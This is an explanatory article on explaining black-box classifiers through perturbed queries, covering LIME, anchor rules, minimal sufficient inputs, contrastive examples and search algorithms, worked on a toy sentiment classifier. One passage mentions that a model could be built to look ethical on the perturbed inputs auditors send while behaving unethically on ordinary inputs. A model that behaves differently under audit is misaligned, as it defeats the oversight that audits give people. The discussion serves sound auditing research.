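# Explaining black-box models with perturbed inputs: minimal sufficient inputs, nearest contrastive examples and anchor rules

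## What an explanation by queries can show

Explanation by perturbed inputs is a family of methods for finding out, without looking inside a machine-learning model, why it gave a particular output. An investigator removes or replaces parts of the original input, runs the model on the altered copies and compares the outputs. If the model still labels a film review "positive" when only two of its words remain, those two words were enough for the label. If replacing one word changes the label to "negative", the label depended on that word, at least with the rest of the review unchanged.

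The investigator needs only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the intermediate values it computes) or gradients (how fast the output changes as an input or a weight changes). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, describes this access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least this much, because queries yield evidence about the actual system whatever its design and take little technical training to send.

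### Features, labels and scores

A *feature* is a unit of the input that the investigator can keep or change, such as a word, a table column or a patch of an image. The model may compute on different units. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that a reader can't interpret, while the explanation concerns only which words are present. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) drew this distinction in *Why Should I Trust You?* and pointed out that the chosen features may be unable to explain some of a model's behavior. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches explains that label, because the tone is in all of them.

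The *label* is the class that the model returns. Many models also return a *score*, which measures how strongly the model favours a class and is often an estimated probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing models after training, illustrates this with sentences from film reviews. Its example model assigns "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive. It assigns "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only a 0.18 probability of being negative, and so 0.82 of being positive, although the correct class is negative. An explanation of that second output has to account for why the model returned "positive", even though that label is wrong.

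A *decision threshold* turns a score into a label. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) write $f(x)$ for the score of an input $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, so the model reaches the decision when $f(x) \ge \tau$. People set $\tau$ differently for different purposes. The drama above counts as positive with a threshold of 0.5 but not with 0.85, the value that Carter and colleagues used for favourable remarks about aroma in beer reviews.

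The *decision boundary* separates the possible inputs that get one label from those that get another. A slight edit can change the label of an input near the boundary, while an input far from it may keep its label even after heavy edits. An investigator who can see the model's score can tell when an edit moves an input towards the boundary, but one who sees only labels can't detect this movement until the input crosses it.

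Authors disagree about whether reading a model's scores still counts as black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes access to sampling probabilities, the chances a language model assigns to each possible next word, as "grey-box", along with partial views of the model's interior. Madsen and colleagues call any method that only evaluates the model "black-box", and their examples freely include probabilities. For an investigator, it matters whether the interface returns scores or only labels, because some methods need scores and others work from labels.

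### Three questions about one output

An investigator can look for a *minimal sufficient input*, a part of the input that preserves the model's prediction when everything else is removed and that can't be reduced further without losing that prediction. Carter and colleagues call these parts "sufficient input subsets" and search for them by masking the other features, which means replacing them with a neutral value meant to carry no information.

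The investigator can also ask for the smallest change to an input that flips its label. The result is a *contrastive example*, which many authors call a "counterfactual": an input close to the original that the model labels differently. For example, it could show a rejected credit applicant a change that would have led the model to approve the application. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) traces the appeal of these examples to everyday reasoning, in which people ask why one thing happened and not another, but says experiments still have to establish that they benefit users. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) warns that a small change in tabular data may not mean a small effort for the person the data describe.

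The remaining question is under which conditions the label stays the same across similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, answer it with an if-then rule called an *anchor rule*. One of their rules, for a program that tags words by part of speech, is that if the word before "play" is a determiner, such as "a", the program tags "play" as a noun. The rule came from one sentence, "I went to a play yesterday", but a reader can use it to predict how the program will tag "play" in other sentences.

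A minimal sufficient input and an anchor rule both identify part of an input that is enough for the model's prediction. A minimal sufficient input is tested by blanking out the other words, while an anchor rule is tested by replacing them with many different words. So a model could return "positive" for the word "fun" alone and still return "negative" for most reviews containing "fun".

### Feature weights and the word "not"

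Another popular kind of explanation gives every feature a number. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also relies on queries. To explain the label of a text, LIME makes many copies of it, drawing at random how many words to keep and which ones. It collects the model's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$, either a probability or simply 1 for the class in question and 0 for any other. Then it fits a linear formula $g$, a weighted sum over the words present, by minimising

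$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z'$ records which words the copy kept, $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. LIME allows only a fixed number of non-zero weights, so the reader gets a short list of words.

A list of word weights can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly, but LIME's weights fell on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader could see from a handful of weights that the classifier had picked up an accident of the dataset.

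LIME's weights can mislead a reader who applies them to another text. The Anchors paper gives an example from a neural network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. For a sentence containing "not bad", which the network labels positive, LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will expect "not" to push the label towards positive, but there it pushes the label towards negative.

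A small calculation shows how this comes about. Imagine a model that returns "positive" for "good" and for "not bad", and "negative" for "bad", "not", "not good" and an empty text. Deleting words from "not bad" gives four copies, counting the original, and only the original scores 1. An ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, all copies counting equally, gives

$$g = -0.25 + 0.5 \cdot [\text{not}] + 0.5 \cdot [\text{bad}],$$

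where a bracket equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. Even "bad" gets a positive weight. Repeat the exercise on "not good", where only the copy "good" scores 1, and the weight of "not" comes out at −0.5. Both fits are correct. No copy of "not bad" contains the word "good", so the first fit carries no information about "not good", and nothing in the number 0.5 warns the reader of that. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, the forerunner of the Anchors paper, had already named the difficulty: an explanation may be faithful near one input while the reader has no easy way to know how far "near" extends. An anchor rule carries its range with it. If "not" and "bad" are both in the text, it applies.

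In a 2018 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchor rules helped students predict a model's output more accurately than weights did in some tests but not others. The 26 students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They saw either weights or anchor rules, then predicted the model's output on new inputs or answered "I don't know". When the model predicted income from a table of personal data, 100% of the predictions students made were right after one rule, and 68.3% after one set of weights. On questions about one image, the figures were 93.0% and 57.5%, compared with 61.5% for students who saw no explanation. On a dataset about reoffending, the figures were nearly equal (97.8% and 98.1%). After a second explanation on the income data, weights were slightly ahead, with 89.9% to 87.4% for rules.

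Students with rules also answered much less often. After one explanation on the income data, they answered for 43.1% of the new inputs, compared with 89.2% for students with weights. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 61 right and 28 wrong answers per hundred inputs with weights, and 43 right and none wrong with a rule. The rule's advantage therefore lay largely in telling students when to abstain, which matters more where a confident mistake does more harm.

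Later work has not settled whether anchor rules are better than LIME. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) summarises the earlier comparisons as mixed, with one study favouring anchor rules and a broader one favouring LIME, and adds a larger experiment with 340 participants. The experiment tested decision trees and linear weights that described a whole model, so its results bear on LIME and anchor rules only indirectly. On mushroom data, participants who could see the explanation predicted the model's output correctly in 78.7% of trials with rules and 65.6% with weights. On wine data, participants working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the mushroom data being less linear. Participants also had to change one attribute of a wine so that the model's output flipped, and they again did better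 with weights (43.6%) than with rules (26.8%). This last task is a search for a contrastive example, which a program can do for them.

Anchor rules are least useful near the model's decision boundary. The Anchors paper includes a married blue-collar worker for whom the model put the probability of a salary above $50,000 at 0.57. Almost any change to his data altered the prediction, so the anchor rule needed nine of his twelve attributes. The rule was precise but covered hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the weights of a linear explanation may give more insight in such a case, though a reader can still apply them to cases where they don't hold.

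Methods for computing weights also disagree with one another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction into contributions from single features. They report that Krishna and colleagues compared six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which altered inputs count as near the original. Minimal sufficient inputs and anchor rules depend on similar choices. Removed words have to be replaced with something, and a different replacement can produce a different explanation.

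### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Our running example is a toy classifier that returns "positive" if a text contains the word "great", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". Otherwise it returns "negative". The input is the four words "great cast, not bad", which the classifier labels "positive". We compute each of the three explanations on this input in later sections.

### Claims that further queries can refute

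Each of the three explanations is a claim about which inputs lead to which outputs, so anyone who can query the model can test it. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, one query containing only part of the input, with the rest masked, shows whether that part is enough to produce the original output. Checking that no smaller part is enough means removing features one at a time and then in larger groups, because removing several features together may preserve the output even when removing any one of them changes it. One query can also confirm that a contrastive example gets a different label, but a closer input with a different label would disprove the claim that it is the nearest.

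An anchor rule is harder to refute because it is a claim about a rate. Ribeiro and colleagues required the model to keep its original prediction on at least 95% of the altered texts that satisfy the rule. If the rule is that reviews containing "not" and "bad" are classified as positive, one such review classified as negative does not refute it, but a few hundred randomly drawn ones would if only 80% were classified as positive.

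None of these tests reveals how the model arrives at its outputs. Carter and colleagues say that their explanations "do not attempt to summarize" the operations inside the model and only point to the information it uses. The toy classifier shows why queries cannot reveal more. One programmer might write it to check for "great" first, another to check for "not" and "bad" first, and a third to look up the label in a table of every possible text. All three programs return the same label for every input, so no series of queries could tell them apart, and every explanation drawn from labels alone is the same for all three.

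Queries also don't show what the model does with inputs that nobody sent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only for the inputs in the audit, and perturbed inputs are often strange, such as sentences with half their words missing. Madsen and colleagues report that a developer can exploit this by building a model that looks ethical on perturbed inputs but behaves unethically on ordinary ones. An investigator who sends such a model only perturbed inputs will explain behaviour that its users never encounter.

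## How perturbed inputs are generated

An investigator generates a perturbed input by choosing which features to keep and what to put in place of the others. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) represents the choice of features as a list $e$ of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature. The function $\text{Replace}(x, e)$ returns a copy of the input $x$ with something uninformative wherever $e$ has a zero. For "great cast, not bad", the list (0, 1, 0, 1) keeps "cast" and "bad" and replaces "great" and "not". An input of $d$ words has $2^d$ possible lists, so this one has 16.

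### Operations on text, tables and images

Deletion removes words from the text and closes the gaps, leaving a shorter text. It requires only the ability to send text to the model, and LIME commonly uses it. The words after a gap move to new positions, and words that were apart become adjacent.

Masking replaces each removed word with a neutral value, so the text keeps its length. The neutral value can be a special token that stands for an unknown or hidden word, or it can be an average. Carter and colleagues replaced the vector of a removed word (the list of numbers that represents it in the model) with the mean vector over the whole vocabulary. For DNA sequences, where four numbers encode the base at each position (A, C, G or T), they set all four to 0.25. Someone who can only send text to the model can't use an average vector, because no word corresponds to it.

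Another operation replaces each removed word with a random word of the same part of speech. Ribeiro and colleagues chose replacements with probability proportional to their similarity to the original word, as measured by word vectors. The perturbed text has the same length as the original and usually the same grammar, though it may make little sense. One program they explained, which answers questions about pictures, answered "dog" to both "What animal is featured in this picture?" and the perturbed version "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

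A language model can also fill the gaps with words that suit the surrounding text. The investigator may use a single completion or average over many, which Hase and colleagues call marginalising. The score for a label $y$ is then

$$\sum_{\tilde{x}} p(y \mid \tilde{x}) \, p(\tilde{x} \mid x, e),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a completed text, $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$ for that text, and $p(\tilde{x} \mid x, e)$ is the probability that the language model gives to the completion. Each completion costs a query to the classifier.

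For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the columns that a rule mentions and copy all the others from a single row of real data. This preserves relations among the copied columns, such as the one between age and education, but not always their relations with the kept columns. For example, if a rule fixes "relationship = husband", the other columns may come from a woman's row.

For images, LIME hides the removed patches, while the anchor method covers them with another image. Ribeiro and colleagues used the anchor method to explain why an image classifier returned "beagle" for a photograph. The classifier still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for composites in which parts of the dog appeared underwater, in the sky or with a human body. The researchers call the composites bizarre but conclude from them that the classifier can identify a beagle without its legs being visible.

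The table shows three of the text operations applied to the running example, with "great" and "not" removed each time. The replacement words are invented but plausible.

| Operation | Perturbed input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "cast, bad" | negative |
| Same part of speech | "superb cast, very bad" | negative |
| Language-model infilling | "strong cast, not bad" | positive |

The last label differs because the language model put "not" back. "Not bad" is a common phrase, so "not" is a likely guess for the gap before "bad". An investigator who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that "cast" and "bad" are enough for a positive label.

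### The perturbation distribution

Estimating how often a prediction holds requires many perturbed inputs, drawn at random from a *perturbation distribution* $D$. (This $D$ is not the distance $D(x,z)$ in LIME's formula.) The distribution determines how likely each feature is to stay unchanged and how likely each possible replacement is. Ribeiro and colleagues write $D(z \mid A)$ for the distribution of perturbed inputs $z$ that satisfy a rule $A$.

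Suppose an investigator keeps "not" in the running example, varies the other three words and measures how often the toy classifier returns "positive". If $D$ deletes each of the three words with probability one half, the classifier returns "positive" unless both "great" and "bad" are deleted, so the rate is 75%. If $D$ always replaces the three words with synonyms, neither "great" nor "bad" appears, and the rate is 0%. If $D$ uses a language model to fill the three gaps, the rate depends on how often the model restores those two words. If it restores "great" in 20% of the copies and, independently, "bad" in 30%, and otherwise picks words that the classifier ignores, the rate is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.7 = 44\%$.

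All three figures are correct for the same classifier and text, because each is an average over a different collection of inputs. A rule's precision therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know $D$. In the extreme case where $D$ always returns the original input, even a rule with no conditions has a precision of 100%.

David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, compared two distributions of perturbed images, using the same original images and classifier. They objected to composites because pasting two ordinary pictures together makes an outlier, and the classifier's response may come from interactions between the pieces. Their alternative uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into images resembling those in a dataset. To perturb an image, their program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the GAN's picture roughly matches the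 patches to be kept. It then pastes the original patches over that picture. Different starting numbers produce different surroundings.

They tested this on handwritten digits, with one image of each digit, 15 patches per image and three runs for each.

| Source of the surroundings | Minutes per explanation | Precision | Patches in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another image | 0.08 | 0.982 | 4.2 |
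| GAN | 4.46 | 0.987 | 1.87 |
| GAN with learned starting points | 1.62 | 0.993 | 1.63 |

The rules shrank by more than half, but David and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about calling this an improvement. If the kept patches contain a curve that occurs only in a handwritten 2, the GAN generates only 2s around it, and the classifier labels these pictures "2" whether or not it relies on that curve. The precisions aren't comparable either, since each is a share of a different set of pictures. Composites are a harder and odder test, because the classifier has to recognise the digit from the kept patches against an unrelated background.

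### Out-of-distribution inputs

An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the model's training data. Composite images usually qualify, as do sentences with most of their words missing. A common objection to such inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reject this version of the objection, arguing that for a given trained model, the cause is clearly the investigator's replacement of some features. Training on masked inputs might have led to a different output, but only by producing a different model.

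Hase and colleagues object that explanations based on inputs unlike the training data are "socially misaligned", because they convey something other than what people take them to convey. People take an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a model to classify the sentiment of single words and then explains its outputs by masking. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The output for this token depends largely on the model's design and on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights. Every word's importance is the difference between the output for that word and the output for the mask token, so it depends on these arbitrary factors too.

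A simple way to test a replacement value is to substitute it for one word and measure how much the output changes. Carter and colleagues did this 10,000 times, each time on a random word from a random beer review. They compared the average vector with a word sampled according to its frequency in the training reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted rating changed by −0.0007 on average with either method. The changes varied slightly more with sampled words (a standard deviation of 0.018, against 0.013). Carter and colleagues chose the average vector because it gives the same result every time and needs fewer queries. Using a vector of zeros, using a padding token and deleting the word all changed the predictions more.

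This check makes only a small change, replacing one word in a long review, whereas a search for a minimal sufficient input masks all but a few words. Two replacement values that give the same results for single words could still give different results when most of the review is masked.

Hase and colleagues tested heavier removal on two language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). They trained the models to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), with ten copies per task, each using a different random seed. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. All the methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how they replaced them.

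They compared five ways of removing tokens: deleting them, replacing them with a mask token, replacing them with a vector of zeros, averaging over a language model's completions, and blocking the network's attention to them. The mask token and blocked attention did best. On SNLI, the better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with zeros than with mask tokens. Averaging over completions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

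The poor result for completions is surprising, since they produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are strange to the model, but accuracy can also fall because a completion changes the correct label. If a language model completes "The acting was ___" with "good" in a hostile review, the text is ordinary and "positive" is a sensible label, but the experiment counts that label as an error. Mask tokens may also have had an advantage because BERT and RoBERTa learned language by guessing masked words, so the ranking may not hold for models trained another way.

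The choice of replacement mattered far less once the models were trained on masked inputs. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with removed tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The largest remaining difference they report between replacement methods was 2.23 points, between the attention setting and zeros with 80% of the tokens removed. They left out averaging over completions because it required too much computation to use during training.

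The explanations looked worse after this training. Sufficiency measures how much confidence a model loses when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good. With a random search for the best words on SNLI, the ordinary models scored −1.54 points, so they were slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full texts. The models trained on masked inputs lost 15.38 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the selected words, where a larger drop is better, cut the ordinary models' confidence by 55.78 points and the other models' by 31.62. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find a set of words that drives the confidence to 0 or 1. The explanations of the ordinary models therefore looked better partly because those models responded erratically to fragments.

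An investigator with only black-box access can't retrain the model, and explanations of a retrained copy may not hold for the model in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction that needs only the classifier's probability for each class. The paper describes medical image classifiers that become biased towards predicting "healthy" when masks cover unimportant regions, even though the tumour is still visible. It measures this bias by how much masking changes the overall mix of predicted classes. An investigator can run a similar check with labels alone by comparing how often the model predicts each label for the original images and for their masked copies.

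Researchers still work around the problem when they evaluate explanations. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of explanations for texts about men and women on five language models. Because earlier studies had suggested that removing whole words gives inaccurate results, they added "soft" versions of the usual measures, which mask part of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance. Someone who can only send text to a model can't use the soft measures, because they require access to the vectors.

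### Odd text or new evidence

If an investigator deletes "great" and the output changes, no new word can have caused the change, because deletion adds none. However, the oddness of the remaining text may have contributed, along with the loss of the word. The text gets odder with each deletion, and models can make high-confidence predictions on fragments that people find meaningless.

Infilling keeps the text fluent, but the inserted words can themselves affect the prediction. If a language model turns "great cast" into "terrible cast" and a sentiment classifier changes its label, the cause may be the loss of "great" or the addition of "terrible", and one query can't separate the two. Averaging over many completions makes the result depend less on any single replacement, but it also hides the importance of words that are easy to guess. If the language model restores a word from context nearly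 every time, the classifier's output hardly changes, and the word looks unimportant even when the classifier depends on it entirely.

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) found a similar tension when it compared five methods of editing text to change a BERT classifier's label, using two datasets. Methods based on large language models wrote natural text but often failed to change the label. Older methods that substitute words were effective at changing it, but they used information from inside the classifier.

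An investigator can reduce the risk by testing both deletion and replacement. If the label changes when a word is deleted and also when it is replaced with each of several fluent alternatives, the cause is probably not odd text or one particular replacement. If the results differ, the investigator can check whether the language model's completions restored the removed word or supplied another with the same effect.

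### Models that answer differently each time

The methods described so far use one output for each perturbed input. A large language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so it may give two different answers to the same prompt. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore argue that comparing one answer before an edit with one answer after it is not enough to show the edit's effect.

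Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt half the time, and changing one word raises this to 90%. If we sample one answer from each version, the two will differ with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$. They would also differ half the time if the change had no effect. An investigator can't distinguish these cases from a single pair of answers, and so has to collect many answers to each version and compare the two sets.

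Rauba and colleagues replace one word at a time with a close synonym supplied by another language model. Their code collects 40 answers to each version of the prompt and turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that two phrasings of the same advice count as close. It then computes the *energy distance* between the original answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the new answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$:

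$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the vectors of two answers. The formula takes twice the average distance between the collections and subtracts the average distance within each. For yes-or-no answers, let $d$ be 0 when two answers match and 1 when they don't. With 20 "yes" answers out of 40 before the change and 36 out of 40 after it, $E = 2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.18 = 0.32$. With 20 both times, $E = 0$.

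Two samples of 40 will rarely match exactly, even when the change had no effect. To allow for this, the code pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recomputes the distance, repeating this 500 times. The *p-value* is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a large distance.

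This method requires many queries. A prompt of 50 words with three synonyms each produces 150 altered prompts. At 40 answers per prompt, that takes 6,040 queries if the investigator reuses one set of answers to the original prompt. The published algorithm collects a new set for every synonym, which raises the total to 12,000. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would need only 151. Testing many words also produces false positives. With one synonym per word and the usual 5% cutoff, two or three of the 50 words would look significant even if none had any effect.

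Rauba and colleagues compared how seven language models, none newer than 2024, ranked the words of a prompt by importance. The highest rank correlation between any two models was 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14. They interpret the low agreement as a real difference between models, but noise could account for some of it. In their example of a patient's medical notes, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and rankings of effects that small can differ by chance.

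Replacing words with synonyms also tests the model's sensitivity to wording, which is narrower than testing whether it uses a word. For example, a model's answers may stay the same when "never" replaces "not", even if deleting "not" could reverse them. The method in Dehghani's (2025) master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, is closer to LIME. It compares a model's outputs for the original and perturbed prompts using another distance between distributions, the Wasserstein distance, and then fits a weighted linear formula that gives each word of the prompt a number.

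The same randomness affects the other explanations. A language model used as the classifier may label a fragment "positive" in 70% of runs. Whether the fragment is sufficient then depends on the rate the investigator requires, and checking this takes repeated queries instead of the single query a deterministic classifier would need.

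## How a minimal sufficient input is found

To state exactly when part of an input is enough for the prediction, let $S$ be the set of features to keep, and let $x_S$ be a copy of the input $x$ with everything else masked. Carter and colleagues call $S$ *sufficient* if

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $\tau$ the decision threshold. An investigator who sees only labels can let $f(x_S)$ be 1 when the model returns the original label and 0 otherwise, and set $\tau = 1$.

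Deciding which sets to query is hard because a review of 100 words has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets. A practical search tries only a tiny fraction of these, so the set it finds may not be the smallest sufficient one.

### Smallest, minimal and 1-minimal sets

Software testers faced the same problem when shortening inputs that crash a program. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* distinguishes three properties that apply directly to classifiers. A *smallest* sufficient set has the fewest features of all sufficient sets. A *minimal* sufficient set has no sufficient proper subset. A *1-minimal* sufficient set is no longer sufficient if any single feature is removed.

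In the running example, {great} is the smallest sufficient set. The set {not, bad} is larger but still minimal, because neither word alone makes the toy classifier return "positive".

A set can be 1-minimal without being minimal. Suppose a second classifier returns "positive" exactly when a text contains "good" and an even number of negations. It labels "never not good" positive. Removing any one of the three words changes the label, so the set is 1-minimal. But the classifier also labels "good" alone positive, and to find that smaller set we have to remove both negations at once.

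Showing that a sufficient set of 20 words is 1-minimal takes 20 queries, one for each word left out, but showing that it is minimal, which is the stronger property, can take $2^{20} - 2 = 1{,}048{,}574$ queries.

### Adjacent words or any words

An investigator can shrink the search by considering only substrings of consecutive words. A text of $p$ words has $p(p+1)/2$ of these, so a 100-word text has 5,050. That is few enough to test them all, starting with the shortest, and the first sufficient one found will be as short as possible.

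Requiring the words to be adjacent can make the answer much longer, though. The toy classifier labels "not really all that bad" positive because of "not" and "bad". A search that can pick any words returns just those two, but the only sufficient substring is the entire text, including three words that the classifier ignores. A substring is easier to read, but a reader can't assume that every word in it matters.

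### Backward selection

SIScollection, the algorithm of Carter and colleagues, allows any subset of features. In each round, it tries masking each remaining feature separately, then permanently masks the one whose masking leaves the highest score. Once every feature is masked, it restores them in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features form the sufficient set.

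Here is the first pass on the running example, with ties broken from the left.

| Words still present | Score if this word is masked | Word removed |
|---|---|---|
| great, cast, not, bad | great 1, cast 1, not 1, bad 1 | great |
| cast, not, bad | cast 1, not 0, bad 0 | cast |
| not, bad | not 0, bad 0 | not |
| bad | bad 0 | bad |

The first pass takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 evaluations. Restoring "bad" gives a score of 0, and restoring "not" as well gives 1, so the algorithm returns {not, bad}. It then masks these two words and starts again on the rest. "Great cast" is still classified as positive, and a second pass returns {great}. "Cast" alone is classified as negative, so the search ends.

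The pass found the larger set first because of the tie in the opening round. The text has two grounds for a positive label, "great" and "not bad", and masking one word can remove only one of them. All four words therefore looked equally dispensable, and the tie-breaking rule happened to discard "great". After that, the pass could only find {not, bad}. If it had broken ties from the right, it would have found {great} first.

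Finer model scores produce fewer ties, but the algorithm may still return a larger set before a smaller one. Carter and colleagues show that if the score is the highest of several values, each produced by a separate group of features, the algorithm returns the groups from highest to lowest value. If "not" and "bad" together scored 0.95 and "great" scored 0.90, the algorithm would return the pair first, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

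Carter and colleagues set three criteria for the collection of sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$, which share no features:

1. Each set is sufficient.
2. No set has a sufficient proper subset.
3. The features outside the collection are not sufficient together.

Their algorithm meets the second criterion only approximately. They prove that each set is 1-minimal and that it is the smallest sufficient set among those the pass visited. The first pass above never visited {great}, so returning {not, bad} is consistent with the proof. They prove the third criterion in a second proposition: masking the whole collection always brings the score below $\tau$, unless the collection already contains every feature.

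The algorithm returns nothing when a fully masked input already gets the label. The toy classifier labels an empty text "negative", so no word in a negative review is needed to produce that label. Carter and colleagues accept this limit because it is hard to say which aspect of an input is responsible for a decision the model makes by default.

Masking continues after the score falls below the threshold because the score can recover. In Carter and colleagues' example of a handwritten 9, the classifier's probability for "9" fell below the threshold of 0.7 during the pass and later rose above it again, with fewer pixels left. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a needlessly large set. The same happens with "never not good". Masking "never" turns the label negative, and masking "not" turns it positive again, so the full pass finds {good}. This result again depends on the tie-breaking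 rule, because a pass that starts from the right discards "good" first and returns all three words.

A search that starts with an empty set and adds the most helpful word at each step can miss words that only help in combination. In "not really all that bad", no single word raises the toy classifier's score above 0, so the search has no basis for choosing "not" over "really". Backward selection starts with both "not" and "bad" in place, so it can detect that removing either one changes the score.

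A first pass over $p$ features takes $p(p+1)/2$ model evaluations, or 307,720 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Finding $k$ sets takes on the order of $p^2k$ evaluations. The evaluations within a round are independent, so someone who runs the model on their own hardware can batch them. Batching also saves time for someone who pays per query, but it doesn't save money.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use a shorter procedure called *input reduction*. It repeatedly deletes the least important word and stops just before the label changes. They define the importance of the word $x_i$ as

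$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $y$ is the original label, $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives it, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. Within a round, $f(y \mid x)$ is the same for every word. The least important word is therefore the one whose removal leaves the highest score, which is also the word that backward selection would choose. Input reduction differs in stopping at the first change of label and in returning a single set.

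On the running example, it deletes "great", then "cast", and stops at "not bad" after 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 queries. On "never not good", it can't delete anything, because deleting any one word changes the label.

Feng and colleagues estimate a word's importance by multiplying its vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. The product approximates how much the score would change without the word. One forward and backward pass through the network gives the estimates for all the words, but this requires access to the model's internals. An investigator with only black-box access can instead delete each word in turn and measure the change in score, which takes one query per remaining word in each round. The gradient method is faster, and Feng and colleagues report that it selects the same words for deletion.

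Measuring importance only once, at the start, would take even less computation, but the values change as words are deleted. In one of the paper's examples, a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" is the most important word at the second step but becomes the least important after one other word is deleted. In the running example, all four words have an importance of zero at the start, so the initial values give no order for deleting them.

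To find shorter results, Feng and colleagues add a *beam search*, which follows several partly reduced texts at once instead of committing to one deletion. It follows at most five, or the length of the original text minus three if that is smaller, but always at least one. For a four-word text, it therefore follows only one. If it followed two, it could keep both "cast, not bad" and "great, not bad", and the latter can still lead to "great".

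When importance is measured by queries, the result is 1-minimal with two classes but may not be with more. Deleting the least important word could make another label the most probable, while deleting a different word might lower the original label's probability further but still leave it the most probable, because the difference is spread over several other labels.

### Delta debugging

Removing one word at a time is slow when most of a text is irrelevant. The *ddmin* algorithm, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed to shorten inputs that crash a program, tries to discard large chunks first. To apply it to a classifier, we replace "the program still crashes" with "the label stays the same". We then proceed as follows, starting with $n = 2$:

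1. Split the text into $n$ chunks of roughly equal size and test each chunk alone. If one keeps the label, discard everything else and start again on that chunk with $n = 2$.
2. If no chunk keeps the label, test the text with each chunk left out. If the label survives, discard that chunk and continue with one chunk fewer, but at least two.
3. If this fails too, double the number of chunks, up to one per word, and return to step 1. Stop when every chunk is already a single word.

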